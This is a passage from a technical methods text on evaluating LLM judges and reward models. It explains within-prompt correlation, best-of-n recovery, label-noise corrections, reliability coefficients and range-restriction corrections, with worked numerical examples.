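Differences between prompts account for 81% of the variance in the gold scores and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores. Agreement within prompts therefore contributes 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) = 0.06 to the correlation, and agreement on prompt averages contributes the other 0.41.

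With the same variance shares and the same agreement on prompt averages, a judge's global correlation would be 0.41 if its within-prompt correlation were zero and 0.63 if it were perfect. A judge that gave every answer its prompt's average gold score would have a higher global correlation, √0.81 = 0.90, even though its scores could not distinguish between answers to the same prompt.

The global and within-prompt correlations should be closer when more of the variance lies within prompts. Landesberg checked this on 512 mathematics prompts with 32 answers each, using correctness as the gold score. 70% of the gold variance lay within prompts, and the correlations were 0.38 globally and 0.30 within prompts.

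Pooling or averaging scores can also lower a metric's correlation with human judgments. Using human judgments of 25 summarization systems, Bhandari and colleagues found that MoverScore's correlation was only 0.05 across the average scores of the extractive systems, but averaged 0.74 among different summaries of the same article. An auditor should therefore calculate both correlations rather than assume which is higher.

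### Recovery and the effect of tied scores

Even the within-prompt correlation doesn't directly measure what best-of-n selection gains. Recovery does, by comparing the judge's choices with random and perfect ones:

recovery = (average gold score of the judge's choices − average for random choices) / (average for perfect choices − average for random choices)

Recovery is 0% for random selection, 100% for perfect selection, and negative when a judge does worse than random. In Landesberg's example of four answers with an average gold score of 0.74, a judge that picks the second-best answer (0.70) instead of the best (0.90) has a recovery of −27%.

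GPT-5's recovery was 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 23%. It picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random guessing. Landesberg calculated the interval by resampling whole prompts, which is right because answers to the same prompt are not independent. Gold labels for a random tenth of the prompts would have given a rougher estimate of 23%, with an interval from 17% to 29%.

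If both scores are normal within each prompt and there are no ties, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation for any number of answers. With a correlation of 0.27, an answer whose proxy score is one standard deviation above the prompt's average has an expected gold score 0.27 standard deviations above average. The highest proxy score and the highest gold score are, on average, equally far above their means in standard deviations, so choosing the answer the judge scores highest achieves 27% of the possible gain.

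GPT-5's recovery was lower than this, probably mainly because of ties. It used only about 20 different scores, and about two-thirds of all pairs were tied. For 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the highest score, so the final choice was partly random. If ties count as coin flips, its pairwise accuracy falls from 67.6% to 55.2%.

Twenty score levels would be enough if the judge spread its scores across them. In Landesberg's simulation, recovery was 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. The heavier loss in practice probably occurs because a judge uses only a few neighboring levels for similar answers. On a sample of 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer reduced ties for the top score from 99% of prompts to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

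In one test on 7,000 pairs, asking the judge to compare two answers directly helped more. It cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%, although 500 very easy pairs inflate the result. But when judges compared all four answers to a prompt with one another, direct comparison did worse than separate scores. Recovery fell from 26% to 12% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 80% to 69% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. GPT-5's 80% with separate scores is far above its 21% in the main study, so a result from one small test may not hold in another.

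Developers can raise a global correlation without changing any of the judge's choices. Landesberg rescaled the scores of five judges with an increasing curve fitted to the gold scores. The global correlation rose by 23% on average, but recovery hardly changed, because an increasing curve keeps the answers to each prompt in the same order. An auditor should ask whether the developers rescaled the scores before calculating the correlation.

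### Prompt-level agreement and easy candidates

In Landesberg's data, including a fifth, deliberately bad answer to each prompt raised GPT-5's pairwise accuracy, global correlation and recovery, although the comparisons among the four similar answers stayed the same.

| Measure | Four similar answers | With the bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Global correlation | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Pairwise accuracy without ties ("sign agreement") | 67.6% | 88.2% |
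| Recovery | 21.0% | 67.2% |

Recovery rises because random selection now picks the bad answer a fifth of the time, so a judge beats random selection just by avoiding it. Suppose GPT-5 never picks the bad answer and still captures 21% of the possible gain among the other four. Its recovery then reaches 67% if the bad answer is about seven times as far below the average of the other four as the best answer is above it.

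Easy candidates inflate the figures in a different way than prompt-level agreement does. To see this in the two-prompt example, suppose each prompt gets a third answer whose gold score and reward model score are both 0.

| Measure | Two answers per prompt | With the third answer |
|---|---|---|
| Global correlation | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Within-prompt correlation | −1.00 | 0.97 |
| Pairwise accuracy within prompts | 0% | 67% |
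| Recovery | −100% | 63% |

The reward model still picks the second-best answer to both prompts. Subtracting the prompt averages exposed this error when each prompt had two answers, but now the terrible answers hide it by creating a large spread within each prompt. Removing easy candidates isn't enough alone either, since Landesberg's global correlation of 0.47 comes from similar answers only and is still mostly agreement about prompts. For a reward model that will choose among similar answers to one prompt, the auditor should therefore remove the easy candidates and then calculate the within-prompt correlation and recovery.

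### Five judges and the limits of the study

Landesberg repeated the test with five other judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 24% |
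| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 19% |

The global correlation is higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge. But it ranks the five judges in the same order as recovery does, while the within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. A global correlation may therefore be good enough for choosing between judges tested on the same responses, even if it overstates how well each one selects responses, though five judges are too few to rely on this.

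Judges with similar within-prompt correlations can also have very different recoveries. In a test where GPT-5.2 supplied the gold scores, GPT-4.1-nano had a global correlation of 0.49 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.29, both close to Gemini's, but its recovery was only 2%. Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 selection becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. The estimates behind this threshold link a correlation of 0.17 to a recovery of 25%, yet the main judge reached only 21% with a correlation of 0.27, so measuring recovery directly is safer.

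The main results come from one judge with one way of scoring. The four answers also come from several models or sets of instructions, while best-of-n selection usually samples all its answers from one model. Landesberg tested single-model sampling in a pilot with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The global correlation was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and recovery was 2%. This matches the pattern in the main results, but 24 prompts are too few for the exact values to be reliable.

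The gold scores are also proxies, which Landesberg took from an earlier evaluation project without checking them against new human ratings. The benchmark by Landesberg and Narayan has almost the same number of prompts, also includes a set of deliberately unhelpful answers, and used GPT-5 as its gold standard. If the scores come from that benchmark, the main test compares GPT-5 with itself, and a correlation of only 0.47 would be surprising. The variance decomposition is valid for any gold score, but the 21% recovery may not hold against human preferences.

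### Agreement on models and on single outputs

The same contrast appears when judges are compared with one another. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score the answers of 32 language models to 100 writing tasks. The models ranged from base models, with no training to follow instructions, to models trained to reason at length. The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.99. Among individual answers from the same model, the average Pearson correlation between two judges' scores was 0.72.

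A high correlation across models is easy to reach here because each model's score is averaged over 100 tasks and the averages ranged from 1.2 to 7.8 on a 1-to-10 scale. Even the 0.72 figure may include agreement about tasks, since each model's outputs answer different prompts. Neither figure measures whether the judges would prefer the same answer to a given prompt.

Song and colleagues also found that judges agreed less on the outputs of better models. Across the 32 models, average quality and agreement had a Spearman correlation of −0.51. Agreement was 0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest scores, and 0.89 for one of the base models. They attribute this to surface features such as fluency and formatting, which are enough to identify bad writing but not to tell good texts apart.

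A narrow range of quality could produce the same pattern, because a strong model's outputs may all be good. The results for the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B-Base, support this explanation. Its outputs averaged 1.2, so most must have been near the bottom of the scale, and agreement on them was only 0.60, even lower than for DeepSeek-R1. Comparing outputs in quality windows of equal width would help separate the two explanations.

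The study has no human ratings, so it can't show which judge is right when they disagree, or whether a score they agree on is correct. One task asked for an investor presentation for an education company in China. Claude and Gemini both scored an answer above 9, although its business model, for-profit school tutoring, had been illegal there since 2021. When Song and colleagues had the judges write down relevant background knowledge first, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini still gave 9.9.

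## Separating noise in the gold labels from error in the reward model

Human ratings could help show which of Song and colleagues' judges was right, but they contain errors too. Experts often disagree about similar responses, and a reward model can't agree with all of them. Low agreement on such responses can therefore come from noisy gold labels as well as a poor reward model.

### Removing label noise from a correlation

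Classical test theory treats every observed score as a true score plus a random error. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the two variances add up to the observed variance. Reliability is the share that comes from the true scores:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Suppose the gold scores have a true variance of 0.64 and an error variance of 0.36, so their reliability is 0.64. On average, the errors don't change the covariance of gold and proxy scores, but they raise the standard deviation of the gold scores from 0.8 to 1. This lowers the correlation to 0.8 times what it would be with error-free gold scores. Spearman's correction for attenuation, published in 1904, reverses the effect:

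corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(gold reliability)

An observed correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.50.

The full formula also divides by the square root of the proxy's reliability. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses this version to estimate how strongly two measures would correlate if neither contained noise. For a reward model, correcting only for noise in the gold scores is better, because developers will select and train with the proxy scores as they are, so random variation in those scores is a real fault.

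Estimating the reliability of the gold labels requires at least two ratings per response. A common method is to split the raters into two halves and correlate their average ratings. The Spearman–Brown formula then converts this correlation into the reliability of an average of any number of ratings. If a single rating has reliability r, the average of m ratings has reliability mr / (1 + (m − 1)r).

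In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe the places in images looked, and a single rating had a reliability of 0.138. Even a perfect model would correlate with one person's ratings at only √0.138 = 0.37. Averaging the available ratings for each image raised this ceiling to 0.74. The tested model reached 0.26, so noise explains only part of its low correlation. By the Spearman–Brown formula, raising the ceiling to 0.90 would take about 27 ratings per image.

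In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared LLM judges with 4,501 ratings by workers who had experience in the relevant occupation. Each response had only one rating, so nobody can estimate how reliable the ratings of single responses are. For the average rating of an occupation, they estimated a reliability of 0.093, which limits any correlation with these averages to about 0.30. After calibration, the judges' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings, and it is unclear how much of the rest was noise.

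But random errors that average zero can't explain a difference in average scores. Claude Opus 4.7 scored responses 3.2 points lower than the workers did on a nine-point scale, so it was stricter.

When reliability is low, the correction becomes unstable. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* obtained corrected correlations above 1, the highest possible value, in 42% of resamples in one version of its analysis of peer reviews. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that underestimating the reliability inflates the corrected correlation. A validation should therefore report the observed correlation and the reliability alongside the corrected correlation.

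### Reliability depends on the range of quality

Reliability depends on which cases are chosen, just as a correlation does. Preacher and colleagues calculated it for a hypothetical 15-item questionnaire. It is 0.81 over the whole distribution, but 0.42 in the middle half and 0.35 in each outer quarter. Reliability is lower in the outer quarters because people within a quarter are similar, which reduces the true variance from 12.01 to 1.25. The error variance falls only from 2.88 to 2.28. Combining the two outer quarters raises the reliability to 0.88, because the distance between them counts as true variance.

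Correcting a correlation therefore requires a reliability from the same range. Suppose a reward model's correlation with the gold scores is 0.30 among middling responses, where the gold reliability is 0.42. The corrected value is 0.30 / √0.42 = 0.46. With the full-range reliability of 0.81, it would be only 0.33, and most of the effect of noise in the gold labels would be counted as reward model error. In the opposite direction, correcting a correlation of 0.70 from the two outer quarters with the middle range's reliability of 0.42 gives 1.08, which is impossible for a correlation.

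The corrected correlation of 0.46 still applies only to middling responses. Estimating the correlation for another range requires a separate correction, and the result depends on which correction is made first.

Removing each prompt's average also narrows the range of gold scores. In Landesberg's data, with four answers per prompt, only 19% of the gold variance lay within prompts. If those gold scores had an overall reliability of 0.90, with independent errors, then errors would make up 10% of the total variance. Subtracting the average of four answers would remove a quarter of this error, so errors would account for 7.5 of the 19 percentage points within prompts. The reliability within prompts would then be 1 − 7.5/19 = 0.61. Correcting for this unreliability would raise the global correlation from 0.47 to 0.50 and the within-prompt correlation from 0.27 to 0.35, so label noise could account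 for part of the difference between them.

A team that selects responses by gold rating also needs fresh ratings to estimate their reliability. Preacher and colleagues show that in the top quarter by observed score, true scores and errors have a correlation of −0.62, because many people are there partly because errors raised their scores. Two standard definitions of reliability then give −0.23 and 1.75, although a share of variance must lie between 0 and 1.

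### Reliability coefficients computed from a judge's scores

Some researchers estimate a judge's reliability from its own scores, which requires no gold labels. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested this with KR-20, an internal-consistency coefficient for yes/no checklists. For K items, it is

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

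If a share p of the responses satisfies an item, the item's variance is p(1 − p). KR-20 is high when the items tend to rank responses the same way, so that good responses satisfy most items and bad responses satisfy few.

Zhu assembled 210 short answers to science questions from prewritten statements, so he knew which of ten checklist items each answer satisfied. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers and returned usable verdicts for 180 of them, with an error rate of 4.72%. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the error-free gold verdicts. A perfect judge would also have scored 0.52, so this mediocre score is not evidence that the judge was unreliable.

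The close match is partly a coincidence. Random errors would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but this judge's errors were concentrated in certain questions and answers, which raised it again.

In a simulation, Zhu varied the judge's error rate and how much the answers differed in quality. The simulation drew each answer's expected share of satisfied items from a range, and the spread in the table is the width of that range.

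| Spread of quality | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KR-20, no errors | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| KR-20, 4.72% errors | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| KR-20, 20% errors | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

With the error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranges from 0.01 to 0.68. A judge that gets a fifth of its verdicts wrong can appear more reliable than a much more accurate judge tested on answers that are more alike.

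Zhu proposes calculating every such coefficient on the gold labels too, which shows what an error-free scorer would get on the same responses. This check revealed a problem with a dependability index that people could mistake for the probability of a correct pass/fail decision. Depending on the pass mark, the index was between 0.52 and 0.74 for the judge, although 90% to 96% of the judge's decisions were correct. The index was similarly low for the error-free gold verdicts, between 0.54 and 0.68.

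Similar KR-20 values for the judge's labels and the gold labels don't prove that the judge is accurate, because KR-20 can miss concentrated errors. Outside a constructed test, the gold labels also contain errors, so their KR-20 isn't the value a perfect scorer would get. The judge's error rates against the gold labels are more informative. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4% of the items that were absent from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, and KR-20 can't detect this leniency.

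Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, vary the judge's prompt to separate the effect of its wording from the quality of the responses. Item response theory comes from educational testing. Here each response takes the place of a student with a hidden ability θ, and each version of the prompt takes the place of a test question. The versions are the original and three copies with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. In the graded response model they use, the probability that a response receives a score of at least k is

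1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here β_k is the quality at which this probability reaches 50%, and α shows how sharply the scores separate good from bad responses. Each version of the prompt has its own α and β_k, but a response keeps the same θ throughout. Choi and colleagues then calculate a marginal reliability:

marginal reliability = variance of the estimated qualities / (variance of the estimated qualities + average error variance of the estimates)

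They accept values above 0.7, a convention in psychometrics, and take a low value to mean that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge".

Zhu objects to the threshold because this reliability also depends on how much the responses vary in quality. The results of Choi and colleagues support the objection. On TopicalChat, a set of dialogues, all seven judges had a reliability between 0.34 and 0.53 for the understandability of replies. GPT-4o's reliability was 0.48 for understandability but 0.84 for coherence on the same data set. One possible reason is that most of the replies were easy to understand, so they differed little in understandability. The rating scale could also determine whether a judge passes the threshold. GPT-4o's reliability for naturalness was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale.

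High reliability doesn't guarantee agreement with people. On image tasks, the judges' reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, but their scores barely correlated with human ratings. The method is useful for finding judges that are sensitive to wording, but it can't replace gold labels.

### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Noise in human labels limits how closely any metric can agree with them. Wei and Jia (2021) point out in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* that even a metric that gave the true quality of every system would correlate imperfectly with noisy human scores. In their translation and summarization data, perfect predictions of which system is better would still contradict the human labels for about 5% of pairs.

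For pairs of responses, we can estimate the ceiling from how often two people agree. Suppose each rater picks the better response with probability q and the raters' errors are independent. A perfect reward model then agrees with a rater with probability q. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is A = q² + (1 − q)². Solving for q gives the ceiling:

q = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

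An agreement rate of 68% gives a ceiling of 80% if all pairs are equally hard. The ceiling is lower if some pairs are harder than others, but it can't fall below the agreement rate of 68%.

A judge may still have much room to improve even when it agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) measured agreement beyond chance with Cohen's kappa. It found 0.395 between two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between the judge and people, and attributed most of the disagreement to ambiguous cases. But if both labels were equally common and people's errors were independent, a perfect judge would reach a kappa of √0.395 ≈ 0.63 with people. The comparison also used only 30 items, which is too few to be conclusive.

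Under the same assumptions, we can correct a measured accuracy for label noise much as Spearman corrected a correlation:

corrected accuracy = 1/2 + (measured accuracy − 1/2) / √(2A − 1)

The table applies this to a hypothetical reward model.

| Gap | Human–human agreement | Ceiling | Measured accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 58% | 70% | 56% | 65% |
| Medium | 68% | 80% | 71% | 85% |
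| Large | 82% | 90% | 86% | 95% |

On small gaps, the measured error rate is 44%, and it would still be 35% with perfect labels. The labels are noisiest there, but noise explains only a fifth of the measured error, compared with almost two-thirds on large gaps. When a reward model is close to guessing, a wrong label makes an error look like a success almost as often as it makes a success look like an error.

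Wei and Jia found the same effect in real data. BLEU disagreed with the human labels on 14.1% of system pairs, and would still have disagreed on 12.7% of pairs with noise-free labels and unlimited test data. Their labels averaged over a thousand judgments per system, so noise may matter more for single responses. Still, a team should measure label noise before blaming it for low accuracy.

### Which labels to collect

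To measure the noise, a team needs repeated, independent gold labels, especially on close pairs. It should also report human–human agreement at each gap size. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of responses again after three days. They chose the same response in 73.9% of the 46 pairs where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6% of the 29 pairs where they had called it slightly better. With so few pairs, this difference could be due to chance. Repeated labels from the same person also don't show how much people differ from one another, so a reward model meant for many users needs labels from different raters.

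The researchers then tested their reward model only on the clear preferences, where its accuracy of 72.8% may be close to the ceiling.

Leaving out disputed pairs also raises human agreement. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) compared individual votes in the preference data set HelpSteer3 with the other annotators' votes. Agreement was 96% for weak preferences and 100% for stronger ones, but the comparison included only votes where the other annotators were unanimous, so these figures can't serve as a ceiling for the whole data set.

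The team should also compare the judge with people separately on items where the human raters agree and on items where they don't. *Beyond correlation* (2024) explains why this split is needed to expose a poor judge. When two people answer a yes/no question differently, any answer the judge gives, even a random one, matches one of them. The judge therefore can't look worse than the people do on these items, and its weaknesses show only on items where people agree.

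Collecting several votes per pair makes the gold label more accurate but the ceiling harder to estimate. *TASTE* (2026), a data set of designers' preferences between AI-generated designs, has five votes per pair. On average, 74.1% of the votes go to the winning design. *TASTE* treats that share as the ceiling for imitating a human rater and calls any accuracy above 78% suspect. That limit may be too low, because a majority of five is less noisy than a single vote. If each designer picked the better design 70% of the time, about 75% of votes would go to the winner, but a model that always picked the better design would match the majority on 84% of pairs.

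An accuracy above the ceiling can be a sign that a model was trained on the test set, as *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) notes. But the ceiling may also be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, an image classifier made fewer errors than the estimated minimum.

A cheaper check is to relabel a sample of the apparent errors. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) had people relabel benchmark items on which at least one of two LLM judges disagreed with the gold label, without showing them the original labels. They also relabeled some items on which both judges matched the gold label. These controls are needed because relabeling only the apparent errors can raise the measured accuracy but never lower it.

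Some disagreement between annotators comes from people wanting different things from a response, rather than from noise. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that the gap between reward model scores for two responses was about as large when annotators were divided as when they largely agreed. More votes on a divided pair would show how opinion splits, but they wouldn't produce a winner that everyone accepts. A validation should therefore report these pairs separately instead of correcting for their disagreement as if it were noise.

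## Correcting a correlation for selection

Spearman's correction deals with noise in the labels but not with how the cases were selected. Psychologists use a second family of corrections for selection. These estimate the correlation in the target population from the correlation in the selected sample and the spread of scores in both.

Karl Pearson derived the formulas in 1903 while studying how natural selection changes the correlations between organs. Robert Thorndike arranged them for hiring research in his 1949 book *Personnel Selection*, and psychologists still call them Cases I, II and III. Carretta and Ree (2021) describe one of his examples in *Correction for Range Restriction*. During the Second World War, 1,036 soldiers entered pilot training regardless of their aptitude scores. Thorndike recalculated the correlations between test scores and training results using only the men who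 would have met the standards used at the end of the war. One test correlated positively with success in the whole group but negatively in this subset.

### Selection on the proxy or the gold score

Case II applies when one of the two scores decided which cases to keep. Let r be the correlation in the selected sample, ρ the correlation in the target population, and k the standard deviation of the deciding score in the sample divided by its standard deviation in the target population. Solving the selection formula for ρ gives

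ρ = r / √(r² + k²(1 − r²))

For a sample of the top and bottom tenths, k is 1.80, and the formula lowers the inflated correlation of 0.72 to 0.72 / √(0.518 + 3.24 × 0.482) = 0.50. For the top tenth alone, k is 0.41, and the formula raises the restricted correlation of 0.23 to 0.23 / √(0.053 + 0.168 × 0.947) = 0.50.

It works equally well for selection on the proxy and on the gold score, as long as k belongs to the score that decided the selection. In the college test data from *Direct Selection*, it turns the correlation of 0.43 among people with high SAT scores into 0.68, close to the 0.66 in the full group. (The chapter misprints the formula, with 1/k where 1/k² belongs, which would give 0.77.)

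Carretta and Ree give a hypothetical example of the kind of correction that Preacher and colleagues had not seen in recent studies of extreme groups. A student keeps the 20% of employees who rated their supervisors most agreeable and the 20% who rated them least agreeable, finds a correlation of 0.53 with another rating, and corrects it to 0.27. That correction requires a k of 2.2. But a sample containing 40% of a group can't have a k above √(1/0.4) = 1.58 relative to that group. If the scores are normally distributed, k is 1.48 and the corrected correlation is 0.39. The 0.27 must therefore be for a norm population whose ratings vary much less than the employees' did.

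Case I covers selection on one score when researchers know only the other score's spread in the target population. This happens with published benchmarks. The builders may have chosen responses by human rating without reporting how much ratings vary in ordinary use, but anyone can run the reward model on ordinary responses and measure the spread of the proxy scores. Let m be the standard deviation of the proxy scores in the sample divided by their standard deviation in the target population. Selection on the gold score leaves the proxy's error variance unchanged, so

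ρ = √(1 − m²(1 − r²))

In the top and bottom tenths by gold score, m is 1.25 and r is 0.72, so the corrected correlation is again √(1 − 1.56 × 0.48) = 0.50.

Case I is fragile, however. In the top tenth by gold score, m is 0.89 and the formula turns 0.23 into 0.50, but it would turn a correlation of zero into 0.46. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much the proxy scores narrowed. The square root also discards the sign, so a reward model that ranked responses backwards would still get a positive estimate.

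In their summary, Carretta and Ree recommend Case I whenever selection was on the criterion, which here is the gold score. In their appendix, they add that the formula requires the standard deviations of the variable that was not selected on. Someone who followed only the summary and entered the gold score's standard deviations would get a corrected correlation of 0.92 for the top tenth, and the square root of a negative number for the two outer tenths.

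### Selection on a third score

Case III is for selection on a third score z, such as a second judge's rating. With p for the proxy and g for the gold score, the formula is

ρ = (r_pg − c r_pz r_gz) / √((1 − c r_pz²)(1 − c r_gz²)), where c = 1 − 1/k_z²

Here k_z is the ratio of standard deviations for the third score, and each r is the correlation between the two scores in its subscript, measured in the selected sample.

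Suppose the proxy and gold scores correlate at 0.50 in the target population, and a second judge's scores correlate at 0.60 with both. If a team keeps only the top and bottom tenths by the second judge's score, the correlation between proxy and gold rises to 0.72, and their correlations with the second judge's scores rise to 0.80. With k_z = 1.80, c is 0.69, and Case III gives (0.72 − 0.69 × 0.64) / (1 − 0.69 × 0.64) = 0.50. Case II, using the spread of the proxy scores, would lower the estimate only to 0.61.

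Brown, Oswald and Converse (2017), in *Estimating Operational Validity Under Incidental Range Restriction*, warn against using the full-population correlation between the selecting score and the predictor. This mistake is easy to make with reward models because both automatic scores are available for every response. In the example, using the full-population value of 0.60 for r_pz would again give 0.61.

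The generating model is also a third variable, but it is categorical. A team could use each model's leaderboard rating as z if both proxy and gold scores rise linearly with that rating. The team can't check this assumption from a sample that contains only one strong and one weak model.

### Choosing the formula

In 2000, Sackett and Yang published a typology of 11 selection scenarios. To place a sample in it, researchers need to establish which variables decided the selection, whether anyone recorded the third variable if there was one, and which spreads they know for the target population. For validating a reward model, the main possibilities are these:

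| What decided the selection | Known spread in the target population | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | Proxy score | Case II |
| Gold score | Gold score | Case II |
| Gold score | Proxy score only | Case I |
| Another recorded score | That score | Case III |
| Several recorded scores | Those scores and their correlations | Lawley's multivariate method |
| Something unrecorded | Proxy and gold scores | Case V, described below |

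Lawley's 1943 method extends the same reasoning to a matrix of variances and covariances. Free software for R handles every row of the table. Revelle's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* documents one such function and notes that later authors changed the case numbers, so comparing formulas is safer than comparing case numbers.

The choice matters most when the proxy and gold scores jointly determined the selection. In *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007) simulated two hiring tests with a correlation of 0.50 and kept the half of applicants with the highest total scores. The correlation fell to 0.05, because applicants with a low score on one test needed a very high score on the other to get in. The Case II correction raised it only to 0.07. When they selected on one test and then on the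 other, the correlation fell only to 0.35, and Case II corrected it to 0.48.

A team might instead select responses by combining the reward model's and the experts' scores. If the true correlation is 0.50 and the team keeps the top and bottom tenths by the sum of the two standardized scores, the correlation among those responses rises to 0.81. The Case II correction lowers it only to 0.65. Case III, with the sum as the third score, recovers 0.50.

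### A reward model with two levels

All these formulas depend on a linear relation. For an example where the relation isn't linear, suppose a reward model gives +1 to every response of above-average quality and −1 to every response below average, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The gold scores are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Over the full range, the covariance of the two scores is the average distance of a gold score from zero, which is 0.798. The proxy scores have a variance of 2, with 1 from the two levels and 1 from the noise. The correlation is therefore 0.798 / √2 = 0.56.

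Now a team keeps only the top and bottom tenths by gold score. The gold scores' average distance from zero rises to 1.755 and their standard deviation to 1.80, while the proxy's variance remains 2. The correlation is 1.755 / (1.80 × √2) = 0.69. The Case II correction lowers this to 0.47, which is too low.

| Responses | True correlation | Value estimated from the tenths |
|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom tenths | 0.69 | – |
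| Full range | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Top half | 0.00 | 0.30 |

The error in the full range is modest, and the corrected 0.47 is still closer to the true value of 0.56 than the uncorrected 0.69 is. The error is larger in the top half, where every response gets +1 plus noise. Reward is therefore uncorrelated with quality there, but the formula predicts a correlation of 0.30, or 0.38 if it starts from the true full-range value. A developer whose language model rarely produces below-average responses would expect the reward model to be moderately useful, when it would rank most of those responses at random.

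Gross and Fleischman (1983), in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, give a ratio, W, that shows which way Case II will err. Its numerator is the regression slope in the selected sample divided by the standard deviation of the errors around the line, and its denominator is the same quotient for the target population. The corrected correlation is exact if W is 1, too low if W is below 1 and too high if W is above 1. W is 0.77 for the reward model with two levels. It is 1.6 for the earlier reward model that identifies only the best and worst tenths, which is why the corrected correlation is too high for that model.

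Measuring W requires data from the target population, but the two ends of a sample allow a partial check. If the relation were linear with a correlation of 0.47, the correlation would be about 0.21 within the top tenth and within the bottom tenth. Here both are zero. With 100 labeled responses in each tenth, the average of the two correlations has a standard error of about 0.07, so the difference between 0.21 and zero would usually be detectable. A match wouldn't prove that the middle follows the same line.

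### Selection on something unrecorded

Often no one recorded what the selection was based on. Employers hire partly on impressions and recommendation letters, and benchmark builders may choose examples that look clear to them. Le and Schmidt (2006), in *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, explain that this makes Case III rarely usable, so researchers usually apply Case II, which typically leaves a restricted correlation too low. They tested an alternative, Case IV, that needs no data on the selecting variable.

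Case IV assumes that selection acts on true scores instead of on noisy measurements. Suppose a benchmark pairs a strong model's responses with a weak model's, which makes the standard deviation of the gold ratings 1.4 times as large as in the target population. If the ratings' variance in that population is set to 1, true quality accounts for 0.64 of it and error for 0.36. The benchmark's ratings then have a variance of 1.4² = 1.96. The error variance is still 0.36, which leaves 1.60 for true quality. The standard deviation of true quality is therefore √(1.60/0.64) = 1.58 times as large as in the population, compared with 1.4 times for the ratings.

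Suppose the observed correlation between the proxy and the ratings is 0.60. The ratings' reliability within the benchmark is 1.60/1.96 = 0.82, so the proxy's correlation with true quality there is 0.60/√0.82 = 0.66. Applying Case II with k = 1.58 reduces this to 0.49 in the target population. Assuming instead that selection was based on the ratings themselves would have given 0.59.

The result depends on the assumption that the unrecorded variable is related to the proxy score only through true quality. Among equally good responses, the reward model must score the strong model's no higher than the weak model's. But Liu and colleagues pointed out that reward models can recognize a strong model's style. *Revisiting Case IV* (2013) calls the assumption untestable and argues that it may be hard to meet. In Le and Schmidt's simulations, Case IV was still more accurate than Case II when the assumption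 failed, but *Revisiting Case IV* argues that earlier simulations missed the full extent of the bias.

Case V avoids this assumption by using the spread of both scores. Bryant and Gokhale published the basic formula in 1972, and later researchers added a correction for measurement error. If the selecting variable is positively related to both scores and selection has widened both, the formula is

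ρ = r k_p k_g − √((k_p² − 1)(k_g² − 1))

where k_p and k_g are the ratios of standard deviations for the proxy and gold scores. The square root is the covariance that selection added. If selection has narrowed both scores, the formula adds √((1 − k_p²)(1 − k_g²)) instead.

*Indirect Selection*, another chapter of the textbook with the college test data, simulates a third variable that correlates at 0.80 with both scores. Keeping only the cases more than one standard deviation from that variable's mean raises the correlation between the scores from 0.50 to 0.74, and both ratios are 1.38. Case V recovers the original correlation, since 0.74 × 1.90 − 0.90 = 0.50.

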